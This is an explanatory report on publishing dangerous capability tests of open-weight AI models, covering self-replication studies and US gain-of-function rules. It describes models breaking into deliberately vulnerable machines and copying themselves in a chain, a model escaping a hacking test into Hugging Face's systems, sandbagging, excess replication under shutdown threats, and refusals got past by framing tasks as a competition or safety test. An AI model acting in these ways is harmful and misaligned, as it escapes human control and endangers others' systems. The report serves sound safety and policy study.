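# Who may publish dangerous capability tests of open-weight AI models: national rules and the gain-of-function precedent

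## What are dangerous capability tests, and what do open weights change?

A dangerous capability test measures whether an AI model can do something that could cause large-scale harm, such as breaking into computer networks or setting up copies of itself on new machines. AI companies run these tests on their own models, and government institutes, non-profit groups and university researchers run them too. Many of them publish the results, and some also publish the test software. Biologists and governments have argued for years about whether anyone should have a say over the publication of gain-of-function research, which gives a biological agent new or stronger properties. The same question now arises for dangerous capability tests.

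Suppose a university team downloads a model that a company in another country has posted online. The team runs the model on its own computers, tests whether it can copy itself to a second machine, and posts a paper the day testing ends. The company had no contract it could use to stop the team and probably did not know about the test. The website hosting the model recorded only the download. The university, the funder or the preprint server (a site where researchers post papers before peer review) might have asked for a review, but only if one of them had a rule for this kind of work and heard about it in time. To stop the work, either country's government would have needed a law covering the experiment or the paper.

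For most researchers, a foreign model is the normal choice. Most of the capable models that anyone can download are Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

### Models, harnesses and elicitation

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service. People often call open-weight models "open source", but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) objects that many developers who release weights withhold the training data or the full code. The weights matter most for a capability test because a tester who has them can retrain the model.

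Self-replication means that a model sets up a running copy of itself, including its weights and supporting software, without human help. An outside team can do the whole experiment only with an open-weight model. A closed model's weights are on the developer's servers, so the team would have to use another model's files as a stand-in. Autonomy evaluations are broader and test how far a model can pursue a long task, obtain resources or keep running without people.

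Both kinds of test require a harness, the software that lets a model use tools and act in steps. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, cites the Cambridge researcher Hanna Foerster, who attributes much of the danger to the harness. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, has said that a weaker model with a better harness could outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. A test result therefore applies to a model and its harness together, and a team that releases a good harness may make many other models more capable.

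Elicitation means drawing out the most a model can do, through prompts, tools or further training. When OpenAI launched its open-weight model gpt-oss, it trained the model towards harmful skills to find out whether a malicious actor could bring it up to a "High" level in biology or hacking, a threshold in the company's own risk framework. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company asked outside assessors to review this work rather than repeat it because few organisations beyond the major AI laboratories have the infrastructure for experiments on that scale. A successful test is good evidence that an ability exists, but a failed one leaves the matter open. If a university group fails to get a model to copy itself, a better-funded group may still succeed. Models can also underperform on purpose when they detect a test, which researchers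 call sandbagging.

### Capability and propensity

A model's capability is what it can do when told to, and its propensity is what it tends to do unasked. To measure the capability for self-replication, a tester tells the model to copy itself and counts the successes, while to measure the propensity, the tester gives it a different task and watches whether it copies itself anyway. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project at OpenAI that covers both. The group, which studies whether AI models work covertly against their developers, will examine whether deliberate testing can elicit attempts to subvert controls and whether such attempts occur in OpenAI's ordinary internal use.

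The difference between capability and propensity affects whether a finding should be published. A person who wants to misuse a model will tell it what to do, so the model only needs to be capable, and its reluctance to act unprompted does not prevent the misuse. A finding about propensity bears mainly on accidents. It helps developers a good deal and misusers little, so withholding it is hard to justify. Readers who confuse capability with propensity will also misjudge the risk, because a model that copied itself on request in most runs has not shown any tendency to escape unprompted.

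Running a dangerous capability test can itself do harm, whatever the testers later publish. Hall recounts that in the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a test meant to measure hacking skill and used that skill to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a company outside the test.

### The five layers of a publication

Such a study has up to five parts that researchers can publish separately. The table shows how useful each part is to someone defending against misuse and to someone attempting it.

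| Layer | Use to a defender | Use to a misuser |
|---|---|---|
| Headline result: which model did what, in how many runs | Shows which threat to prepare for, and how soon | Shows that an attempt is worth making, and with which model |
| Method: the design of the tasks, the prompts and the elicitation | Lets other researchers judge the result and repeat it | Saves time on approaches that fail |
| Test software: the harness and the test environment | Allows the same test on each new model | Provides a working agent that someone would otherwise have to build |
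| Run records: logs of every step the model took | Allows a check of the claim, and helps in building detectors | Provides worked examples, which can also serve as training data |
| Modified model: weights after further training | Allows trials of defences against the worst case | Provides the capability itself, ready to run |

Risk generally increases from the top layer to the bottom, but not always. For example, two sentences of method may contain the one idea that made the test succeed, while a crude harness adds nothing to what programmers can already find online. The riskier layers also have benefits. Readers have to take a headline result on trust if it comes without a method or records, and Solaiman complained in EconoTimes that the field's inconsistent methods already make results hard to compare. She also noted that repeating a test may require the model's weights, which only open-weight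 developers release.

### What the developer of a closed model can refuse

With a closed model, the developer decides who tests it in depth and has a large say in which layers are published. Anyone with an account can test the public service. But testers need the company's permission to use a version without safeguards, an unreleased model or a record of the model's reasoning, and the company attaches conditions.

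Those conditions used to include a right to block publication. One contract extract that OpenAI made public in November 2025 allows outside testers to publish only after the company has reviewed the text and approved it in writing. It also treats everything an unreleased model produces as confidential. Another extract exempts academic results from confidentiality if they were obtained with a publicly available version. Anthropic held a similar power. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed one of its risk reports for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they disclose that the company could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it. It cut nothing, and they made only minor changes after its comments.

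Anthropic changed its terms for independent evaluators in October 2026. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access like an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. The company said it would still keep some information private because malicious actors could use some of it and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). It can require redactions within categories fixed in advance, but according to EconoTimes it also decides which passages fall into them.

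Anthropic used that right extensively in the first large assessment under the new arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that this had happened and printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The stated reason was competition between developers, which is a different concern from misuse, and readers cannot check how well it fits each redaction.

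OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four outside groups working under different terms: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on the company's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as their developers intend. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on each request for further access, receives the report before release and may ask Transluce to remove non-public information. Transluce may not publish any result about a model that exists only inside OpenAI. In return, it can state publicly which requests OpenAI declined and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, and the full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

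Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let OpenAI ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

Critics think these terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the groups seemed free to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.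 By 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly so far that Apollo could not answer its main questions.

Anthropic had made the same point about missing standards in September, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Evaluators have begun to write their own standards. Transluce will document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from an association called the AI Evaluator Forum. For now, each company negotiates its own terms with each evaluator, and an evaluator that dislikes the terms can only decline the work or object publicly.

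### What changes when anyone can download the model

Once a model is on the tester's own computer, neither its developer nor anyone else can withhold access or make it conditional on an advance copy of the paper or on redactions. A licence could in theory forbid certain tests or uses, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that such terms have much effect. They cite reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open-weight models although the licence prohibited military use.

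The developer of an open-weight model also cannot recall or alter the copies that people have downloaded, though it can improve the next version. When researchers find that a closed model will do something dangerous, the company can change the safeguards for every user at once, so it is reasonable to ask the researchers to wait. Security specialists do the same when they report a software flaw to the manufacturer and publish after the fix. Users of an open-weight model can deliberately remove its safeguards with inexpensive further training, and Özcan and colleagues describe research in which well-meaning users weakened them by accident. Delaying publication does not make an open-weight model safer, but it may still help third parties, such as the operators of computer systems that the model could attack.

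People draw opposite conclusions from this. Some think researchers should withhold more when they test open models, since a weakness they publish will remain usable for as long as copies of the model exist. Others think secrecy achieves little, because anyone inclined to misuse the model already has it and can run the same experiment, while defenders who have not run it stay uninformed. Much depends on how hard the experiment is to repeat. If a graduate student could reproduce it in a week with ordinary tools, withholding the paper protects very little. If the result took expensive retraining, like OpenAI's of gpt-oss, the modified model and perhaps the training recipe are scarce, and the argument for withholding them is much stronger.

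Open weights also help defenders directly. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company first tried to analyse the attack with commercial American models, but their safety restrictions stopped them from analysing some of the malicious code. It then used a Chinese open-weight model. Foerster told Hall that some providers give special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study offensive capabilities find it much harder to get. Open models are often the only practical way for those academics to do their research.

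### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open models determines how long a closed developer's controls are worth something. Once an open model reaches the same ability, any team can test for it and publish, whatever the closed developer redacted. Published estimates of the lag measure different things:

- In 2024 the research group Epoch AI put it at about 5 to 22 months depending on the task, a figure that Özcan and colleagues cite and that now mainly has historical interest.
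- In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek said that its new V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models in performance, as reported in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. This is a company's judgement of its own product.
- In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for the leading open-weight models, in cyber capabilities only, according to Hedlin.

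The lag probably did shrink from 2024 to 2026, but the size of the change is uncertain because Epoch AI compared models across several tasks and the British institute looked at one field. The British figure is the most useful of the three because it comes from a body that has no model to sell and concerns skills a model would need to establish itself on other people's machines. It does not measure self-replication or long-term autonomy, which also depend on the harness and on how well the model recovers from its own mistakes. If the same lag applied to them, an ability that a closed model first showed in January would appear in a downloadable one between May and August.

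## What have published tests of self-replication found, and what did their authors release?

Researchers in China, Britain, the United States and Sweden have published tests of self-replication since December 2024. Success rates range from 0% to 100%, but they do not form a trend, because each group gave its models different help and defined replication differently. In the most demanding test so far, a downloaded model broke into a series of other machines and set up working copies of itself on them. The researchers had built those machines to be easy to break into and told the model where to find them.

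### Copying with access already supplied

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported the first complete success at self-replication in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). They tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, in ten trials each. Their harness let the model run commands on a computer and made it plan three steps ahead. They told the model to replicate itself as a running instance on the local device. A trial succeeded if a separate copy with the same functions was running at the end and no person had helped. Qwen succeeded in nine trials and Llama in five, and neither model refused in any trial.

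Pan and colleagues first used two computers on a local network and saw a copy reach the second, but they ran the counted trials on one isolated machine, where the copies appeared alongside the original. The model started in a folder that held its own weights and code, so it mainly had to work out how to start a second instance. This was fairly hard for models of that time. Some runs took more than 30 steps, and in three trials Llama never worked out a procedure that would have produced a live copy. With only ten trials per model, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 60% to 98% for nine successes and 24% to 76% for five, so chance could explain the gap between the two models.

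The paper also describes a model that avoided shutdown by copying itself. The researchers had added code that detected the shutdown signal and prompted the model to replicate before it was shut down. A malicious operator could set this up, but the result is no evidence that the model wanted to survive.

Three months later the group tested 32 models from American, Chinese, European and Emirati developers, again with ten trials each. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) report in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that 11 succeeded at least once, although some passages of the paper count nine. This time the model had to log in to a separate container, an isolated environment that behaves like a second computer, on the same physical server. It then had to transfer its files, install missing software and start both the language model and the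 harness. The researchers put the login details in the instruction and left scripts in the model's folder for starting it. They stopped larger models after two hours and smaller ones after 40 minutes.

Qwen2.5 32B and the French model Mistral Large each had a replication success rate of 70%, compared with 30% for Qwen2.5 14B, which runs on a good personal computer. A model's replication rate had a correlation of 0.69 with its score on a broad benchmark, which suggests that the ability to replicate comes with general ability. If so, withholding a paper about replication will not prevent the next generation of models from having that ability.

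OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models on parts of the same task and reported that the models mostly failed. Pan and colleagues suspect that the companies' elicitation was too weak, but could not find the cause because the companies had published too little about their harnesses. The Fudan group describes its own harness inconsistently. The paper calls it generic and not specially designed for dangerous capabilities, while the project page, Fudan University's *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, credits a "novel capability elicitation technique" and an optimised harness. The finding is mainly about the models if an ordinary harness was enough, but if the harness made the difference, it is the part that would most help a misuser.

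### Testing the skills separately

RepliBench, a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, has 20 evaluations covering four abilities that make up self-replication: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, replicating onto that computing power, and staying there. Tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying capacity from a cloud provider.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. The strongest models did best at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install themselves and keep their access. The institute warns that its tasks are simplified and that current models would be unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It had not seen any model try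 to replicate spontaneously.

A score averaged over separate tasks overstates the chance of completing all of them in a row. If replication took four steps and a model had an independent 60% chance of succeeding at each, it would complete all four about 13% of the time.

The institute's wider autonomy tests show a similar rise. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40%. According to the report, open models are about four months behind closed ones on a general benchmark, but up to eight months behind on METR's tests of longer tasks. Replication is a long task, so the larger figure may better predict when an open model will match a closed one at replication.

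Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025), a group at American colleges and a small company, built a second benchmark of separate tasks, *SOCK*. They tested eight models once on each of five tasks: copying their program code within a folder, starting a new process, keeping one running in the background, scheduling a restart, and copying the code into a neighbouring container. The models passed 26 of the 40 runs (65%). No task required a model to move its weights, and some accepted a harmless script in place of a copy. The results therefore show that models can handle ordinary system administration, which is far short of self-replication as Pan and colleagues defined it.

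SOCK's overall score would be a poor basis for a rule. It combines success with speed, stealth and economy, and one very low task score can pull down the total. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all five tasks and scored 7.58 out of 100, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two and scored 52.76. A regulator ranking models by this score would treat Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the more dangerous of the two, even though it failed most of the tasks.

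### Replication without an instruction

All of these tests measured capability. The Shanghai AI Laboratory turned to propensity, first in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) and then in a larger study of 21 open-weight and closed models, *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). The larger study made each model responsible for an online service running on a cluster, a group of computers managed together. The model could change how many copies of the service were running. In one setting it had to keep the service healthy under a heavy load, and in the other it had to keep the service available while an automatic process removed copies. Neither instruction mentioned replication. Each model had ten trials per setting.

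The main measure was the overuse rate, the share of trials in which a model made more copies than the task required. Over half of the models showed what the researchers call a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication. The same model could behave very differently in the two settings. Under heavy load, Qwen2.5 72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both made copies in every trial, but only Qwen made too many, and it did so every time. When the automatic process was removing copies, Claude made too many in 90% of trials and Qwen in none.

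Zhang and colleagues define replication as copying weights, code and supporting software to other machines without supervision, but they apply the term loosely. In the first setting, they counted a single command that tells the cluster's management software to run more copies, which administrators use every day. The closed models stayed on their developers' servers throughout, so the extra copies could not have contained their weights. In the second setting, the instruction was to keep the service available despite the reductions, and starting new copies is a reasonable way to do that. The study is decent evidence that models take more resources than they need when instructions are vague, but it provides little evidence about whether they would try to escape.

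The finding about self-preservation is weaker still. When the researchers forbade OpenAI's o4-mini to use cluster resources, it made copies in two of ten trials, down from nine. When they added that failure would lead to its shutdown, it made copies in three. They read this as a tendency to disregard limits under threat, but the difference is one trial, along with two cases of overuse where there had been none. They also write that the Claude models stopped replicating once forbidden, but their results show Claude Sonnet 4 still replicating in all ten trials. Readers can check these points because the paper prints the full instructions and the results for individual models, which shows why the method layer is useful.

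### Breaking into the target first

In May 2026 the American non-profit Palisade Research removed the largest help that earlier tests had given the model, which was access to the target machine. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, placed a model on one machine and gave it the address of another, which ran a web application with a deliberate security flaw. The model had to find the flaw, take control of the machine, transfer its weights and harness, and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

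Air and colleagues tested four open-weight Qwen models. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of the runs in which it did not refuse, and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B in 33%. The larger model gained full control of the target in 30 of 47 runs but produced only nine working copies. Most of its failures came after the break-in, when one agent handed the copying over to a second. The team attributes these later failures mainly to full context windows (the limited text a model can work with at once) and to transfers that timed out. A better harness could probably fix both. The team did not tune its harnesses for these models or retrain any of them, and Alibaba has since released stronger ones, so the rates probably understate what a downloadable model can do now.

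The researchers also tested closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which installed Qwen3.5-122B on the target as a stand-in for their own weights. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs in which it did not refuse, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81%. These rates measure only breaking in and installing another company's model. To copy itself, a closed model would first have to steal its own weights. If downloadable models trailed closed ones on this task by the four to seven months that the British institute estimated for cyber skills, they would have matched Opus 4.6 between June and September 2026.

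In some runs the agent downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, so moving the weights is hardly a barrier for an open-weight model. Replication adds another running copy on someone else's hardware.

Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could make further copies. They ran Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada with a single instruction and prepared three targets, in the United States, Finland and India, each with a different flaw. The model broke into the first target and started a copy of itself there. That copy attacked the second target, and the copy on the second attacked the third. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human involvement, and the researchers then stopped it. One completed chain shows that the sequence is possible, but not how often it would work. In a related test in containers, where the agent also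 had to launch the next attack itself, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 2 of 32 runs.

Air and colleagues acknowledge that the targets were easy. Each had a single simple flaw and none of the defences that a company would normally run, such as software that detects intruders. Each also stored login details in a place where real web applications rarely keep them. Every target had graphics processors powerful enough to run the model, which few machines on the internet have, and enough disk space for the weights, about 119 gigabytes for Qwen3.5-122B. The model did not have to find its targets. The authors think finding suitable, reachable and vulnerable machines would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they did not test this.

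### Which runs count

The success rates in the Palisade study leave out every run in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs. Its nine successes are 19% of the 47 runs in which it did not refuse, but 7% of all 124. The choice of denominator affects the other models to different degrees:

| Model | Working copies | Runs without refusal | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 | 47 (19%) | 124 (7%) |
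| Qwen3.5-35B | 0 | 25 (0%) | 26 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 | 31 (13%) | 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 48 (33%) | 59 (27%) |
| GPT-5.4, installing Qwen | 12 | 36 (33%) | 82 (15%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, installing Qwen | 29 | 36 (81%) | 40 (73%) |

Qwen3.5-122B does better than Qwen3.6-35B on the first count but worse on the second. Air and colleagues emphasise that the small Qwen3.6-27B matches GPT-5.4, but over all runs it did nearly twice as well.

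Both figures are legitimate, but they suit different kinds of model. The 19% figure, which ignores refusals, is more relevant to the misuse of an open-weight model, because a user can reword the request or train the refusals away. The researchers found that they could often get past a refusal by presenting the task as a hacking competition or a safety test. Users cannot retrain a closed model, so refusals are part of its protection, and a rate that ignores them exaggerates the danger to the public. The all-runs figure also has a weakness, because it depends heavily on the situation and the wording. Qwen3.5-122B refused in none of 114 runs at the second stage of the container chain and in 78% of 421 runs at the third.

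A law that set a threshold for self-replication would need to specify in advance whether refusals count as failures, which instructions and harness to use, and how much access to provide. If the law applied to any model that replicated itself in 10% of attempts but didn't specify how to count them, Qwen3.5-122B would be covered under one count but not the other, and whoever reported the result could choose which count to use.

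It would also need to specify the number of attempts. At 7% per run, ten independent runs would produce at least one working copy about 53% of the time, and at 19%, about 88% of the time. RepliBench has used such a measure. According to Air and colleagues' summary of its results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks when one success in ten attempts was enough, which is a much lower bar than succeeding in half of all attempts.

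### Reproduction in the biological sense

A paper from November 2026 shows that a law would also have to define the word "self-replication". In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) asks whether a language model can reproduce and evolve as living things do. Copying a weight file does not qualify, because an exact copy has no variation for natural selection to work on. Hintze, who works at Dalarna University in Sweden and Michigan State University, instead had small models write out a "genome", a program that trains a new model to write out the same program. Errors in writing out the program act as mutations.

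The models were tiny by current standards, with at most about 1.2 million parameters, and ran in a sandbox without network access. In one population of 100, the share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92% over 16 generations. Hintze also asked larger models to write such a genome. Five of nine flagship models and two of seven mid-sized open-weight models produced one that worked for two generations. Claude Opus 5.5 had written the study's own genomes as a coding assistant, but its provider's filter blocked a direct request for one.

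The risk here is remote. Hintze concludes that it is not yet practical for a large model to reproduce by teaching its offspring, because each one would need billions of words or word fragments and days of computing. But a rule that required approval for any publication on "self-replicating AI" would cover this paper as well as Palisade's. A definition based on the transfer of a model's weights to a machine that the model's operator does not control would cover Palisade's paper but not Hintze's. It would also exclude most of what Zhang and colleagues and Raizada and colleagues measured.

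### How much help the testers gave

Critics of the early tests object that the researchers did nearly all the hard parts for the models. The Fudan researchers gave their models a machine, permission to use it, easy access to their own files and an explicit order to replicate. In METR's account of the threat, which Pan and colleagues summarise, a model would have to do much more, including earning money, buying computing power with it, installing itself there and adapting when its plans failed. The Fudan group replies that acquiring resources is a separate ability, and that people already give AI agents access to other machines for convenience. This reply supports the claim that these models could copy themselves in 2024, but not the first paper's prediction that humanity would "eventually lose control" of such systems if the risk stayed unknown.

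Later tests partly address the objection. The British institute tested whether models could obtain money and computing power, but as separate tasks. Palisade's models had to gain access themselves and complete the whole sequence, and in the chain their copies had to do the same. Zhang and colleagues dropped the instruction to replicate, but used a much looser definition of replication.

Other parts of the objection still stand. None of these studies required a model to find its own victims on the open internet, get past active defences or keep control of a machine after someone noticed the intrusion. Defenders might also detect the copying, since a 119-gigabyte transfer and a sudden load on the graphics processors are both visible. Air and colleagues reply that such activity is routine on machines used for AI, and that a new copy takes 30 to 60 minutes while companies typically need ten days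 to discover an intrusion. Neither side has tested this, and a realistic test would be hard to run safely.

### What the authors released

The groups differed in how much they published. The British institute published the trends it found and a general account of its methods, but withheld the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. The first Fudan paper includes the full log of a successful run. The second describes the harness in detail, includes the steps a person would take to copy the system by hand, and announces the harness's release.

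Palisade tested the most dangerous combination of skills and published almost everything, including the instructions, the target environments, the setup scripts and records of the runs. Repeating the experiment is cheap because the harnesses it used for the Qwen models were already public coding tools, and the smaller models ran on hardware that rents for one or two dollars an hour. Palisade had no modified model to release because it had not retrained one.

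| Study | Country of authors | Origin of models | Result | Layers released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, December 2024 | China | United States and China, open-weight | 9 of 10 and 5 of 10 trials, on the same machine | Headline result, method, log of one successful run |
| Pan and colleagues, March 2025 | China | United States, China, France and United Arab Emirates, almost all open-weight | 11 of 32 models succeeded at least once, with login details supplied | Headline result, detailed method, extracts from runs; the authors also announce the harness |
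| UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 | United Kingdom | Leading closed and open-weight models, not broken down by country | From under 5% to over 60% on 11 separate evaluations, 2023 to 2025 | Headline result, general method; details of high-risk tasks withheld |
| Zhang and colleagues, September 2025 | China | Mainly United States and China, open-weight and closed | Over half of 21 models tended to make too many copies of a service | Headline result, method with full instructions, test software |
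| Raizada and colleagues, September 2025 | United States | United States and China, mostly closed | 26 of 40 combinations of model and task passed, without moving weights | Headline result, method, test software, run records |
| Air and colleagues, May 2026 | United States | China for the copied weights; United States for the closed models | Best open-weight model: 16 of 48 non-refusing runs, or 16 of all 59; one chain of three copies | Headline result, method, test software, run records |
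| Hintze, November 2026 | Sweden and United States | Tiny models built for the study; genomes also written by larger models from several developers | Small models reproduced by training offspring and evolved | Headline result, method, the instruction and the replicating programs |

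## How has the United States governed gain-of-function research?

The American government controls gain-of-function research mainly through the conditions on its research grants, because Congress has never banned the experiments in general. Officials have rewritten the rules several times since 2012, usually after an alarming experiment, a laboratory accident or the COVID-19 pandemic. The current policy, dated 20 July 2026, is the first to prohibit federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research outright. It does not bind laboratories that take no federal money, and it gives no official a general power to block a paper's publication.

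| Rules | What they covered | Who judged the work | Sanction | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use policies, 2012 and 2014 | Seven kinds of outcome, for 15 listed agents and toxins | Funding agencies, and later universities too | Loss of federal funding | Agents missing from the list |
| Funding pause, 2014 | Work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Funding agencies | No new federal money | Disputes about which projects qualified |
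| Review framework (P3CO), 2017 | Enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic | A committee at the health department | Refusal of funding, or conditions on it | Other agencies built no review |
| Combined policy, 2024 | Dual-use research and enhanced pandemic pathogens together | Scientists, universities and agencies | Loss of federal funding | Unclear terms; replaced before it could be tried |
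| Executive Order 14292, 2025 | Seven kinds of outcome, for any infectious agent or toxin | Grant holders and agencies | Suspended or terminated funding | No lasting rules for over a year |
| High-risk research policy, 2026 | Seven kinds of outcome, for any harmful biological agent | Scientists, universities, agencies and one national review body | Loss of funding, a bar of up to five years, possible fraud liability | Privately funded work |

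### From a list of agents to a pause in funding

The sequence began with *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2004 National Research Council report better known as the Fink report, after its chair. It followed the anthrax letters of 2001 and warned that legitimate biology could help people who wanted to do harm. It recommended a review of "experiments of concern", according to *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025). The government then created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which could advise but not issue orders.

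The board helped to establish the term "dual-use research of concern", meaning legitimate research whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. In 2012, during a dispute over two papers on bird flu, the government told funding agencies to look for such research among their own grants. A companion policy in 2014 gave universities a similar duty. A project needed review only if it involved one of 15 listed agents and toxins and could produce one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent easier to transmit. Scientists could check the list quickly, but no experiment on an unlisted virus, such as a coronavirus, needed review.

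In October 2014 the White House paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) traces the decision to the bird flu studies and to a series of unrelated accidents at government laboratories. An institute within the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, naming the work it thought the pause covered.

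It is uncertain how much research stopped. A shorter brief from the Congressional Research Service (2025) counts 18 affected projects, seven of which later received exemptions, leaving 11. But in its longer report, the service says it could not determine with certainty which projects ultimately paused.

One NIH-funded project that went ahead later became notorious. Researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China were modifying a bat coronavirus with spike proteins from related viruses. Spike proteins help a virus attach to its host. Critics argue that the pause should have covered this work because the modified virus could infect human cells. Others reply that the original virus could too, so the experiment had not enhanced it. Both sides accept the same facts about the virus but disagree about what counts as a gain of function. NIH reportedly agreed that the project was outside the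 pause.

### The 2017 framework

The White House issued guidance for a permanent review in January 2017, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ended the pause that December by adopting its own version. The framework, known as P3CO ("potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight"), covered federally funded work reasonably expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, meaning one that had been made more transmissible or virulent and could cause a pandemic. It had no list of agents. A funding agency such as NIH decided which proposals met the description and sent them to an HHS committee, which could advise against funding or attach conditions. According to the Congressional Research Service, HHS was the only department that built such a process.

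By the usual count, only three proposals reached the committee in the framework's first five years. The number could be so low because little American research was this dangerous, because scientists redesigned their experiments to avoid review, or because NIH failed to refer proposals it should have. People outside the agencies can't tell which from the count alone, because they couldn't inspect the proposals that weren't referred.

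Such work could go ahead without the committee, as it did at Boston University in 2022. Researchers there altered the virus that causes COVID-19 and tested it on mice, and NIH learned enough to object only after they had posted their results. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022), NIH rebuked the university for not asking permission, although the altered strain was less lethal than the original. The framework depended on the researchers, the university or the funder recognising a risky experiment in advance, and here the university and NIH disagreed about whether permission was needed.

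### The policy that lasted a year on paper

In February 2022 the government asked the advisory board, NSABB, to evaluate both the dual-use policies and the 2017 framework. The board assigned this to two working groups (NSABB 2023). The White House published a combined policy in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes the change to the pandemic and to concern about the American-funded work in Wuhan. The new rules required special review for more studies than before, but fewer than an earlier proposal would have.

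Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter control, gave the policy an A minus in a *New York Times* report (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He thought it was clearer and more specific than the old guidance, but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects.

Some of the people who would have to apply the policy found it much less clear. In October 2024, Gillum and colleagues held a two-day workshop with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and scientists, some of whom were unsure which experiments the policy covered. Participants asked what "directly" and "reasonably" meant in the definition of dual-use research, and what would count as "highly transmissible". One pointed out that scientists on an ordinary campus change the range of hosts that common laboratory organisms can infect "all the time". Others wanted case studies, or defined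 levels of confidence like those in intelligence assessments. The policy required a "risk mitigation plan", but one participant could not tell whether that meant changing the experiment, using another organism, restricting the paper or not doing the research at all. The organisers invited the participants, so the workshop is not evidence of how widespread the confusion was.

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The order defined dangerous gain-of-function research as work that could cause disease by making an infectious agent or toxin more pathogenic or more transmissible. The definition covered only research that could have significant consequences for society and that sought or achieved one of seven outcomes, which were nearly the same as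 those in the 2012 policy. In June, according to the University of Maine, NIH announced that it would terminate support for such research by foreign entities in countries of concern or in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for all other such research. It also told grant holders to review their own projects.

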